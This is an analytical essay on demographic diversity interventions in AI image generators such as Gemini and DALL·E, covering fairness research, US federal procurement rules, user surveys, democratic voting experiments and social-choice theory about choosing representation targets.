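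Prompts fix traits to different degrees, so a developer who wants variety "unless the context rules it out" has to decide how lopsided a group must be before the context rules it out. If 85 percent is enough, "the head of a Fortune 500 company" counts as fixing gender and the model shows only men, just as it would under the typical-case target. A threshold of 99 percent avoids this but would let the software add variety to many historical prompts. Gemini, however, made mistakes even on prompts where the context clearly ruled variety out.

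### Whether a picture of an invented person can be false

Gemini's critics complained of inaccuracy, but it isn't obvious what could be inaccurate about a picture of someone who doesn't exist. A generated picture of an imaginary chief executive can't get the face wrong in the way a painter's portrait of a real one can.

A picture can still be inaccurate for its prompt. "The Founding Fathers" refers to particular men, none of whom was Black, so a picture of a Black man doesn't show any of them. "A German soldier in 1943" refers to a kind of person, and a single picture could in principle show a rare exception, so the complaint has to be that the picture is wildly untypical or that a series of such pictures gives a false idea of the army. A single picture of a woman for "a CEO" isn't wildly untypical, because plenty of chief executives are women. Only the distribution of outputs could mislead,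 and only people who take the pictures as a sample of chief executives.

So accuracy is a strong objection to Black Founding Fathers and a much weaker one to an even split of chief executives. How people use a picture also matters. A Black Founding Father is a mistake in a history textbook but could be right on a poster for a play.

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) begin with Gemini's soldiers and draw a related distinction for language models, between descriptive questions about how the world is and normative questions about how it should be. The answer to a normative question depends on values that the questioner has to state. Tasks that don't specify which kind of answer is wanted are called correlation tasks. By these definitions, a request for the Founding Fathers is descriptive and a request for "a CEO" is a correlation task. They left correlation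 tasks out of their own test because they considered them too underspecified to mark, although more than half of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks they reviewed were of that type.

### When an instruction to be fair makes answers worse

The test by Wang and colleagues has 16,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of them, the right answer is to treat two groups differently. For example, a US shop that bans headwear may turn away a job applicant who wears a baseball cap to the interview, but must by law accommodate one who wears a hijab. In the other half, the right answer is to treat the groups alike. GPT-4o scored at least 0.97 out of 1 on older fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new test's measures, where guessing would score 0.33.

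Wang and colleagues then added standard debiasing instructions, such as a request to avoid bias and stereotypes. In nearly every case, the models got worse at recognising real differences. A model might correctly answer that women were overrepresented in some occupation, but answer that neither gender was after being told to be fair. This looks like the mistake Gemini made with pictures, where a general instruction overrode a fact available to the model. Encouraging models to notice differences didn't solve the problem, because they also began to treat groups differently where they shouldn't.

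Those models were from 2024, and a later paper gives more reason for hope. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that models can recognise the differences but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut when they have to identify a difference and decide what follows from it in a single step. Separating the two steps worked better than single-step methods across four benchmarks and ten models. An image product could similarly check first whether the prompt settles who should appear, and add variety only if it doesn't.

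### How much accuracy diversity instructions cost

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured the problem in pictures of historical events. Each of its 756 cases pairs an event with a type of participant. GPT-4o proposed the events and used Wikipedia passages to label which racial or gender groups took part. Two people checked a sample and found about 93 percent of the labels correct.

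The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to show the participants' faces, with and without a phrase such as "from diverse racial groups". A classifier then sorted the faces into seven racial groups. A picture's accuracy was the share of those seven groups that it correctly included or correctly left out. Here are DALL·E 3's results for race:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Average surplus of racial groups per picture |
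|---|---|---|
| No addition | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Diversity phrase | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| Diversity phrase plus facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |

The phrase lowered DALL·E 3's accuracy by about 8 percentage points and Stable Diffusion's by about 5, from 63.7 to 58.6 percent. Both models were unreliable even without it. OpenAI's own prompt rewriting might explain some of DALL·E 3's errors in that case, but Stable Diffusion doesn't rewrite prompts and started at about the same accuracy. The face classifier must also have added errors.

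Wan and colleagues lead with a more dramatic number, a 182 percent increase in the gap between the diversity shown and the real diversity. This averages DALL·E 3's results for race and gender under two phrases. The gap for race rose by 50 percent under one phrase and 63 percent under the other. The gap for gender rose by more than 300 percent under each, but it started small, rising from about 5 percentage points to 21.

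In the last row of the table, which matters most for the argument about debiasing, a language model read relevant Wikipedia passages and wrote the facts into the prompt. The prompt still included the diversity phrase, yet the pictures were more accurate than with no intervention. The "tax" therefore comes from giving every prompt the same instruction rather than from seeking variety. This remedy helps less with "a CEO", because looking up the facts would supply a workforce figure, and people disagree about whether the pictures should match it.

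### Software that reads too much into a place

Gemini's tuning did not account for context, but software that rewrites prompts can also exaggerate it. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, audited the prompt rewriting in DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. They wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", combined them with 31 pairings of a place and a language, and examined the words the software added.

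The rewritten prompts for the United States were the most similar to those for prompts that named no place, so the software's default is roughly American. For other places, the software added clichés, such as pyramids for Egypt and sombreros and mariachi bands for Mexico. It added snow and birch trees for Finland even when the prompt was about advertising or politics. In Swiss and Nordic settings, at least one of the ten most distinctive added words appeared in 77 to 96 percent of prompts, whatever the subject.

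Urman and colleagues tested whether the rewriting caused the clichés in the pictures by giving GPT-Image-1.5's original and rewritten prompts to two open models that do no rewriting. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of the Australian pictures only with the rewritten prompts. India was a partial exception, because the image models themselves added clichés. The main version of the test covered only four English-speaking countries, so the causal finding is less general than the audit of the prompts' wording.

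The audit measured cultural stereotypes rather than shares of gender or race, but its findings also matter for any attempt to fix those shares. A developer could retrain an image network until its outputs were perfectly balanced and still ship a skewed product, because another model rewrites the prompts first. Most users can't see the rewriting or turn it off, although programmers who use the companies' APIs can read the rewritten text. Urman and colleagues deliberately don't specify how Finland should look. They think researchers should work this out with the people whose cultures the pictures show.

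### What the federal rules require

In July 2025, President Trump used images like Gemini's as a reason for US federal policy. His Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, cites a major model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order blames "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which it defines to include "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs".

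The order sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must be truthful when users ask for factual information or analysis, and must prioritise historical accuracy. Under "ideological neutrality", a model must not take political sides or slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

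The order has little force over image generators, even though it begins by discussing images. It defines a language model as one that generates "natural-language responses", which excludes systems that only make images. It also applies only to government purchases, on the grounds that the federal government should hesitate to regulate what private companies sell to everyone else.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out presidential policy, supplied the details in December 2025 in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). OMB told agencies to request four things from vendors of language models: an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or its data, guides for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies can also ask for more, such as bias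 test results or the hidden instructions that steer a model. Agencies that buy image tools must use the guidance to decide which documents to request, but only "where practicable". All agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

Vought repeats the order's definition of neutrality but omits the words "such as DEI". Under both definitions, neutrality depends on what developers intend and disclose rather than on who appears in the pictures, and neither sets a target.

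This leaves hard cases open. In the older Stable Diffusion model's pictures, for example, 22 percent of social workers were women, against 82 percent in the US workforce. Raising the figure to 82 percent would make the pictures more accurate, which fits the order's stated concern for truth, but the developer would also be deliberately changing how often women appear, which looks like manipulation of sexual representation. The order gives no way to choose between these readings. A developer who left the figure at 22 percent would seem to comply with the order, since nobody intended that result.

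The exception for disclosure could matter more than the rest. The White House instructed OMB to let vendors meet the neutrality condition by being open about ideological judgements, such as by disclosing the model's hidden instructions. OpenAI's secret prompt additions in 2022 would have had trouble meeting this condition. A product that showed users its target might pass even if half the chief executives in its images were women. The White House's position on disclosure was similar to that of the forum users and academics who had complained about DALL·E 2.

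### Responses to the rules

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) supports the goal of unbiased government systems but criticises the enforcement. Vendors can evaluate themselves, and complaints may go to the vendor instead of the government. Agencies have to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most major developers already had contracts.

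Merve Hickok's main test case is Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI. A coalition including Hickok's own organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, warned OMB that Grok violated the order. It cited outputs about a "white genocide" in South Africa and others that repeated Holocaust denial. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had told senators that the consequences for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". As of March 2026, according to Hickok, the administration had taken no action and was expanding its use of Grok. If so, the rules' first serious test went badly. But the outputs were text, and none of Hickok's examples concerns which people an image generator shows.

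Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* described the memo more mildly, as close to the government's normal handling of high-risk contracts. The word "woke" appears in the memo only in the title of the order. That counts somewhat in the memo's favour, since a contract officer can check for a missing document more easily than for an ideology. But David Sacks, the administration's AI adviser, had said the order was mainly aimed at DEI, so a vendor might reasonably worry that agencies would apply the neutral wording to only one side.

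The best defence of the order is its stated reason, that the government shouldn't buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda. Even Google would agree that pictures of the Founding Fathers should be accurate. The defence is weaker where the order covers racial and sexual representation in general, not just historical figures, because a picture of either a man or a woman is accurate for most jobs.

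### Which critics rejected the aim

One way to sort the criticisms is to ask what would have satisfied the critic.

| Intervention | Criticism | What would have satisfied the critic |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | OpenAI changed prompts secretly and without consent | Disclosure, or a way to turn it off |
| DALL·E 2 | The problem lies in the data or the culture | A deeper remedy |
| DALL·E 2 | Diversity conceals racial injustice (Offert and Phan) | No output distribution |
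| DALL·E 3 | Too few people of Asian ancestry (Brookings) | Success at OpenAI's own aim |
| DALL·E 3 | Perhaps too many female scientists | Depends on the target |
| Gemini | False historical figures, refusals to show white people | Success at Google's own aim |
| Gemini | Manipulated racial and sexual representation (White House) | Giving up the aim |

The White House's objection is the clearest support for the argument. Google wanted ordinary prompts to produce a range of people, and the order treats deliberate changes made for that purpose as part of the problem. Better detection of historical prompts would have removed the order's most embarrassing example, but the White House would still have had the same objection.

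The question about female scientists might also support the argument, if the person asking would object to an even split too. Offert and Phan also reject OpenAI's aim, but not because they prefer a different distribution. No choice of weights would have satisfied them, so their complaint would stand even if everyone agreed on a target. It supports the argument's prediction that interventions draw criticism, but not the reason the argument gives for that criticism.

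Sorting critics by their stated objections probably undercounts the people who rejected the aim. Someone who opposes any deliberate variety had good reason to share Gemini's pictures of Nazi soldiers rather than a picture of a female firefighter, because almost everyone agrees that the soldiers are absurd. Some of the anger at Gemini's historical mistakes was surely anger at the whole policy.

Even so, developers and users often miss their own aims by a wide margin, which would draw criticism even if everyone agreed on what is fair. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) added explicit requests for diversity to prompts for five occupations on five models. Grok-2's images of chief executives went from no women to all women, and Stable Diffusion XL Turbo's images of nurses went from all white to all Black. Among Imagen 4's chief executives labelled Asian, Black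 or white, the white share fell from 100 percent to zero.

Each of these results comes from only ten pictures, but chance is unlikely to explain the extremes. A model equally likely to depict a man or a woman in each picture would produce all women in about one of every thousand sets of ten. Anyone who asked for diversity and got ten people of the same kind can reasonably complain, whichever of the usual targets they prefer.

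### Changes that caused no row

DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 and Gemini are well documented partly because people argued about them, so they are a poor sample for testing a claim about every intervention.

OpenAI has made at least two less publicized changes to address bias. Before releasing DALL·E 2, it filtered unwanted images out of the training data and found that the filtering had created or amplified demographic biases for prompts such as "a ceo". OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company then adjusted for this so that the filtered model would be no more biased than an unfiltered one. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and relied more on narrow ones, partly because the old filters had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women.

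Both changes were deliberate and affected how often women appeared. Neither became a scandal, perhaps partly because their aim was modest. OpenAI was undoing a side effect of its own filters. People who want equal shares of men and women and people who want shares that match the workforce could both accept that without agreeing on what the final shares should be.

But a lack of complaints about an intervention doesn't show that people approve of it. A change to a training filter shifts the distribution of outputs, which nobody can see in a single picture, whereas one picture of a Black Founding Father is enough for a viral post. Public controversy therefore tends to be about interventions that go wrong on prompts with an obvious right answer. A fair test of the prediction would need a full list of interventions, compiled without regard to press coverage, which only the companies could supply.

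## What people say they want, and what happens when they vote

Public arguments about image generators are a poor guide to what most people want, because people who are happy with a picture rarely post about it. Researchers can ask everyone the same question in a survey and use a vote to turn the answers into a decision. They have tried both for pictures of chief executives.

### A survey of 719 Americans

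The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that Richter and colleagues published in August 2026. Their 719 US participants were representative of the country in age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant first estimated 15 statistics, such as how many out of ten firefighters are men. Nine, on subjects such as depression, were there only to disguise the study's purpose. The other six were about chief executives, firefighters, nurses, thieves, terrorists and "kindergartners". "Kindergartners" evidently meant kindergarten teachers, since participants estimated that 79 percent of them were women.

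The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of the six roles and showed them eleven generated pictures, each with ten people in that role. The number of women in the pictures ranged from zero to ten. Participants said which mix they found appropriate.

On average, people wanted pictures close to what they believed the real shares to be. For firefighters, kindergarten teachers and thieves, the average preferred share did not differ significantly from the average estimate. For the other three roles, the preferred share was closer than the estimate to an even split, but still differed significantly from it. Men and women gave similar answers, as did people with low and high scores on a questionnaire about sexist attitudes. Richter and colleagues conclude that users want pictures to reflect reality as they perceive it, and that equal and corrective targets play little role.

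The answers about CEOs fit that conclusion least well. Participants estimated that 80 percent of CEOs were men but wanted men to make up about 66 percent of the CEOs in the pictures, which is almost as close to an even split as to their estimate.

### What the averages hide

An average of 80 percent men could mean that everybody wants 80 percent. It could also mean that six people in ten want only men and the other four want an even split. Richter and colleagues therefore sorted the individual answers as well, comparing the mix each person chose with that person's own estimate:

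| Role | Same as estimate | Even split | Majority reversed | Smaller majority than estimated | Larger majority than estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 18% | 5% | 16% | 43% | 12% |
| Firefighter | 32% | 4% | 10% | 14% | 37% |
| Nurse | 26% | 9% | 12% | 29% | 18% |
| Kindergarten teacher | 30% | 3% | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| Terrorist | 24% | 3% | 13% | 23% | 32% |
| Thief | 26% | 4% | 12% | 14% | 31% |

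The rows leave out a few people who thought the role was evenly split or got its majority gender wrong. Across all six roles, 26 percent of participants matched their own estimate exactly, 5 percent chose equality and 12 percent reversed the majority. Another 14 percent supported the typical-case target, and they make up about half of the last column.

For firefighters, the average preference matched the average estimate largely because opposite preferences cancelled out. About 37 percent wanted the pictures to be more male than they thought the job was, and 28 percent wanted them to be less male. For CEOs, people most often wanted a compromise, with men in the majority but by less than in real life.

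The 26 percent probably understates how many people wanted to copy reality. Participants had given 15 estimates and may have forgotten the relevant one, and about a third of all answers differed from that estimate by exactly one person out of ten. Counting those answers as matches would raise the figure to nearly 60 percent, but that would be too high, because someone who estimated nine men and chose ten may have wanted the typical case rather than a copy of reality.

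The 12 percent who reversed the majority are harder to interpret. Richter and colleagues count them as supporters of the corrective target, but 13 percent of those asked about terrorists wanted mostly women, which is hard to see as affirmative action. Some of these people may have answered carelessly or misread the pictures. If about one answer in eight is noise, few of the 16 percent who wanted mostly female CEOs supported correction.

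People's wishes also followed their beliefs less closely than the averages suggest. In an analysis that controlled for the type of role, someone whose estimate was 10 points higher wanted only about 4.5 points more men in the pictures.

The study covered only gender, in one country. It also asked about pictures that each showed ten people, whereas someone who enters "a CEO" usually gets a picture of one person. A viewer might object to a picture of ten men around a table because it looks like a club that excludes women, but not mind ten separate portraits of men shown to ten different users.

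Participants also did not learn the real figures before choosing, and on average they underestimated the share of women among all US chief executives. In this experiment, someone who wants accurate pictures would have given the same answer as someone who wants pictures that look familiar. But only the first would need to change their answer on learning the true share, so the two would want different things from a developer who knows the statistics.

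Richter and colleagues say that "user preferences alone cannot determine what is ethically appropriate". They accept that designers may depart from what users expect if they are open about the values behind the decision. They are right to be careful. If the survey had asked about the ethnicity of people in the terrorist category, many estimates might have reflected prejudice, and popular demand for images that match that prejudice would not be a good reason to produce them.

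### A vote on "a nurse helping a CEO"

OpenAI has paid for an attempt to put the question to a vote. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in deciding democratically how AI systems should behave. One of the suggested questions was how models should balance diverse and homogeneous pictures for prompts like "a CEO", "a doctor" or "a nurse", since they can produce either. OpenAI was more interested in better procedures than in the answers, which it did not intend to be binding.

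The Inclusive.AI project asked people whom technology companies seldom consult about this question. Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making*, report on 177 participants. The first round had 102 people from the Global South, in countries such as Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria, and the second had 75 blind people living in the United States. An earlier report on the project gives a total of 183 participants, and the University of Illinois' *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI* gives 235. OpenAI had asked grant recipients for at least 500.

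Participants looked at pictures that DALL·E had made for "A nurse helping a CEO". They discussed them with a chatbot and then with each other in an online forum, and finally voted on four proposals that the researchers had drawn from these discussions:

1. Use the current model as it is.
2. Use additional information about the user.
3. Track users' preferences and apply them.
4. Add specific flags or tags to requests.

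None of these options sets a target for what the pictures should show. If the third won, OpenAI would know to personalise the pictures, but not what to show a new user whose preferences it doesn't know. So although the question was how to depict a CEO, people voted on who or what should decide.

The researchers tested four combinations of two ways to count voting tokens and two ways to distribute them. Under the method they call ranked voting, people divided their tokens among the proposals and each token counted as one vote. Under quadratic voting, the number of votes was the square root of the number of tokens, so 4 tokens counted as 2 votes. Either everyone had the same number of tokens, or a fifth of the participants had 80 percent of them.

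In the unequal version, each favoured participant had 16 times as many tokens as each of the others. Under quadratic voting, a favoured participant who put every token on one proposal would cast only four times as many votes as another participant who did the same. If everyone did so, the favoured fifth would cast half of the votes, instead of the 80 percent they would cast if each token counted as one vote.

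Sharma and colleagues also recommend quadratic voting because it helps minorities who feel strongly. This benefit is doubtful in a one-time vote where everyone has the same number of tokens. If each person has 100, someone who cares about only one proposal gets 10 votes for it, while someone who spreads the tokens evenly gets 5 votes for each of the four proposals, or 20 in all. People with strong feelings gain more from quadratic voting when they can save their tokens for the issues that matter most to them.

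The 2026 paper gives the average share of tokens that each proposal received, without naming winners:

| Participants and voting set-up | Keep model | User information | Track preferences | Flags or tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global South, quadratic, equal | 16% | 16% | 32% | 26% |
| Global South, quadratic, 20/80 | 9% | 15% | 34% | 26% |
| Global South, ranked, equal | 15% | 25% | 32% | 21% |
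| Global South, ranked, 20/80 | 11% | 28% | 30% | 23% |
| Blind US users, quadratic, equal | 12% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Blind US users, quadratic, 20/80 | 11% | 21% | 32% | 34% |
| Blind US users, ranked, equal | 5% | 18% | 36% | 41% |
| Blind US users, ranked, 20/80 | 11% | 28% | 38% | 22% |

Tracking preferences was the option with the highest average in all four Global South groups. Among blind US users, flags or tags had the highest average in three groups and tracking preferences in the fourth. The option with the highest average did not necessarily win the vote, because the averages weight everyone equally, while the count gave some people more tokens or took square roots. Sharma, Kwon and colleagues say in the earlier report, *Inclusive.AI*, that the different set-ups produced different winners.

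The evidence that the voting rule decides what the public wants is weak. Each set-up had a different group of 18 to 27 people, so the winners may have differed because the voters did. In the three blind groups where flags or tags led, they led by only 2 to 5 points, which could easily be due to chance. Among Global South participants, the voting method was statistically significantly associated with people's choices, but this disappeared when the analysis allowed the method and the token shares to interact. Counting the same ballots under every rule would better isolate the effect of the rule.

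Participants judged quadratic voting with equal tokens the most democratic combination overall. They rated quadratic voting about 0.4 points fairer than ranked voting on a five-point scale, but lower on several other measures, including civil liberties and participatory democracy.

The discussions were in some ways more informative than the vote. Neither group rejected stereotypes outright, and some participants in both thought a female nurse was right because most nurses are women. That agrees with the survey by Richter and colleagues. A few put representation ahead of statistical accuracy, and some worried that pictures tailored to each user would narrow people's exposure to other cultures. Many wanted several different pictures to choose from. One Global South participant complained that the nurse stood oddly close to the CEO, a problem none of the four proposals addressed.

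### Complaints about how a group looks

Like most of the artists' complaints about Stable Diffusion 3, that objection is about how people are depicted rather than how many are shown. Depiction is also the main concern in much of the research that starts by asking the people shown.

Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, held focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. Participants suggested subjects for prompts and later discussed four pictures for each prompt. Four is too few to estimate how often something appears, and the researchers did not set out to do that. The discussions revealed three kinds of failure. Some pictures did not show the requested cultural subject at all, some fell back on a dominant culture, and others repeated tropes about South Asia.

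Participants accepted that a South Asian family can look many ways, but expected a famous building such as the Badshahi Mosque to look like the real building. One Pakistani participant also wanted to know whether a recognisable subject would look exotic, as in a Western painting of the East, or closer to South Asian art. The models tested are now old, and the participants were English speakers, about half of them academics, so the study is better evidence of what people can object to than of how common each objection is.

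Disabled people have raised similar complaints. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) followed up an earlier focus-group study by using software to identify what appeared in generated pictures. Nearly all the pictures of "a person with a disability" included a wheelchair. For a chronic illness, the model often showed people in hospital beds with their faces covered, a problem that changing the proportion of women would not fix.

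In *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) had disability organisations define how they want to appear. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) builds on this work with three organisations: one for people with vision impairments in Kenya, one for people of short stature in Kenya and one for little people in the United States. Each organisation collected 400 real photographs and described what mattered in them. A leader chosen by the community then rated generated pictures from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a model to predict the ratings. The predictions agreed with the community's ratings significantly better than standard automatic measures did, although one organisation supplied too few ratings for a reliable result.

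The Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments wanted pictures to show blind students learning and blind people pursuing careers. It hoped to counter the belief that educating blind children is pointless because they have few job prospects. This goal is closer to the reasoning behind the corrective target than to what most US survey participants chose. The difference may arise because the organisation's members were judging pictures of people like themselves, while most survey participants were judging pictures of other people.

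Asking the people shown does not end the disagreement, though. A single leader's ratings stand for the whole community, and some members may want something else even after long consultation. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) acknowledges a similar problem with using broad terms such as "Indigenous" and "Dalit" for large populations. Participants in *Back to the Communities* (2025) doubted that numbers could fully capture cultural sensitivity and feared that developers could rig an assessment by relying on whatever is easy to count, and even a unanimous vote on shares would not resolve these concerns.

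### When a majority can settle on one number

Suppose the question really is only about shares, and people vote on targets directly. A common worry is that majority voting can go round in circles. Three voters might rank three options so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

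- It works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

Majority voting can still settle on a target when there is only one trait with two groups. Every target is then a single number, such as the percentage of men among pictured CEOs. Suppose each voter has an ideal number and, of any two targets on the same side of it, prefers the nearer one. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Duncan Black, another economist, showed in 1948 that under these conditions the median ideal (the middle one when all the ideals are in order) cannot lose a majority vote to any other target.

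If a rival is above the median, everyone whose ideal is at or below the median is closer to the median than to the rival. Those people are at least half of all voters, so the rival cannot beat the median. The same argument works in reverse for a rival below the median. With an odd number of voters, the median wins outright. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply here because it requires a rule to work for every possible set of rankings, and single-peaked preferences rule out the ones that cause trouble.

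If preferences are single-peaked, the survey results rule out an even split as the winner of a vote. For CEOs, 21 percent of participants chose an even split or a majority of women. Even if everyone missing from the table did the same, the share would be only 27 percent, so the median participant wanted at least 60 percent men. A target of 60 percent men would therefore beat an even split by at least 73 to 27. By the same calculation, an even split would lose heavily for all six roles.

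The median is also harder to manipulate than the average. If five voters want 50, 60, 70, 90 and 100 percent men, the median is 70 and the average is 74. If the first voter pretends to want 0 percent, the average falls to 64 but the median stays at 70. A voter below the median can only raise it by lying, which moves the result further from what they want. Most voting rules lack this protection. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Sharma, Kwon and colleagues mention in their report, implies that with three or more possible winners and no restriction on preferences, every rule either leaves room for some tactical voting or lets one person decide.

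Whether real preferences are single-peaked is less certain. The many people who chose a compromise for CEOs probably do prefer nearer numbers. But someone might want an even split because it is fair and, failing that, 90 percent men because it is true of the largest companies, while disliking 70 percent because it is neither. A third of voters with that view is enough to bring back the circle:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
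|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 90% men | 70% men | 50% men |
| One third | 70% men | 50% men | 90% men |
| One third | 50% men | 90% men | 70% men |

Here 90 beats 70, 70 beats 50 and 50 beats 90, each time with two thirds of the votes.

### Two traits and no stable winner

Adding a second trait usually removes the stable winner even if everyone prefers whatever is nearer to their ideal. Suppose three voters care about the share of women and the share of dark-skinned people among pictured CEOs, and judge a target by its straight-line distance from their ideal. Ann wants 50 percent women and 10 percent dark skin, Ben wants 10 and 10, and Cara wants 30 and 50. Their distances from three possible targets are:

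| Target (women, dark skin) | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (30%, 10%) | 20.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| Q (35%, 15%) | 15.8 | 25.5 | 35.4 |
| R (25%, 25%) | 29.2 | 21.2 | 25.5 |

Target P uses the median for each trait, but Ann and Cara prefer Q to P. Ben and Cara prefer R to Q, and Ann and Ben prefer P to R. Each target therefore loses a majority vote to another, and any other combination of shares would also lose to some alternative. A stable winner exists only in special cases, such as when the voters' ideals lie on one line or balance in opposite pairs around a central point.

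The difficulty also arises with a single trait that has three or more categories. A target for three racial groups consists of two numbers that can vary separately, since the third share is whatever remains. A target for the seven groups in some face collections has six. The reassuring result about the median therefore applies to gender when it has only two categories, but not to most questions about race.

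Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when there is no stable winner and voters judge by distance, as above, a series of majority votes can lead from any target to any other. Whoever chooses the order of the votes can therefore strongly influence the outcome. This matters because companies run most of these exercises. *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, published in the newsletter demnext, criticizes the fact that AI labs keep control of the agenda when they consult the public and that the results remain advisory.

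One remedy is to vote on each trait separately, which would lead to P in the example. The result is stable as long as nobody can propose changing both shares at once. But separate votes don't control how traits are combined, so dark-skinned women could still be missing. Other rules, such as adding up points, can also always pick a winner, but different rules may pick different winners.

### The people who lose the vote

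A target that no alternative can defeat in a vote can still leave most people dissatisfied. In the example with five voters, the winning target is the median, 70 percent men. If everyone accepts a target within 10 points of their ideal, only the voters who want 60 and 70 percent are satisfied. The target is 20 or 30 points away from what the other three want. Voting selects one target but doesn't bring the other voters' ideals any closer to it, so the proof that one set of outputs cannot satisfy distant camps still applies.

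OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes small groups who felt strongly that restricting a chatbot's answers to certain questions was always wrong, and who strongly disagreed with the results of majority votes. Several teams also found that public views changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so a target that wins a vote might not be the median view a few days later.

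Tanusree Sharma, who led Inclusive.AI, says in Penn State's *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools* that the aim is to "balance the tension between majority rule and minority protection". That balance is easier to reach when a proposal leaves room for different preferences. One team in the OpenAI programme looked for guidelines that opposing groups could both support, and every guideline it produced with US participants, including those on vaccines, had more than 72 percent support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. A rule that the model should offer several different people to choose from might get similar support, since many Inclusive.AI participants asked for this, but the developer would still have to decide how many of the people shown should be women.

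## Whether an intervention can be judged without full agreement

A vote can give a developer one target, but some people will still want another. Their dissent is decisive under step 5 of the argument against debiasing, which rests on the assumption that people must generally agree on a standard before anyone can use it to judge. Some of the best reasons to take that assumption seriously predate image generators by decades.

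### Problems that nobody can state neutrally

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, argued that social policy problems differ in kind from engineering problems. An engineer can usually say what a bridge has to do before designing it, and others can check whether it does. Rittel and Webber called policy problems "wicked" because stating the problem already involves choosing much of the answer.

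Someone who says that a model shows too few women in pictures of chief executives must have in mind a number that would be enough. A critic who says instead that the model exaggerates the imbalance in real boardrooms has already chosen the workforce as the standard. There seems to be no description of the fault that both would accept and that a developer could also use to decide when to stop.

Rittel and Webber conclude that a pluralistic society has "no objective definition of equity" and that its policies can't be "meaningfully correct or false". If they are right, when a company announces that it has debiased its model, only people who share its standard of fairness need to agree that it succeeded.

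However, they think answers to wicked problems can still be judged as good or bad, though not as true or false. In their view, many people are entitled to make that judgement, but none has the authority to settle the matter for everyone. They also allow talk of optimal solutions if someone first imposes "severe qualifications". Naming a target in advance is one such qualification.

### A championship with no points system

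The philosopher Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, gave a fuller account of why some disagreements never end. He imagined a sport similar to skittles, with no points or judges, in which the team that plays best is the champion. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and each team's supporters sincerely call their own side the champions. They disagree about both who plays best and what playing best means.

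Gallie thought that words such as "art" and "democracy" work like this, and he listed seven conditions for such a concept. A fair mix of people in generated pictures meets most of them:

| Condition | A "fair" mix of people |
|---|---|
| The word praises an achievement | Yes |
| The achievement has several parts | Accuracy, equal standing, variety |
| People can rank the parts differently | Proportional targets put accuracy first, equal ones put equal standing first |
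| Changing circumstances can alter what counts | Yes, as workforces and uses of pictures change |
| Each side knows that others dispute its use | True of researchers, less clearly of users |
| All sides look back to the same original example | Doubtful |
| Competition between the sides improves the achievement | Possible, but untested |

The shared example matters because it distinguishes a real dispute about one concept from a confusion between several. Gallie's teams all learned the game by imitating the same earlier players, so they are trying to do the same thing. It is hard to name a comparable example for image generators. Perhaps people who want accurate pictures and people who want equal standing want different things and call both "fair". If so, an evaluator can test for each separately without a common standard, just as someone can test a car for both speed and comfort.

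If the contest is real, Gallie accepts that no general principle can decide it, but he denies that this makes the arguments worthless. He describes a wavering supporter who sees a rival team play so well that he changes sides. The same performance also has some force for loyal supporters of his old team, who don't switch but become a little less sure.

The same can happen with images. A wavering supporter of proportional representation might switch to equal shares after hearing the objection about copying crime statistics. A firmer supporter might keep proportional representation but apply it only to images of occupations. Both responses are sensible, and neither requires a principle that everyone accepts.

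Gallie adds that a waverer would have less reason to switch if he could stay uncommitted forever, but people often can't, and developers of image models can't either.

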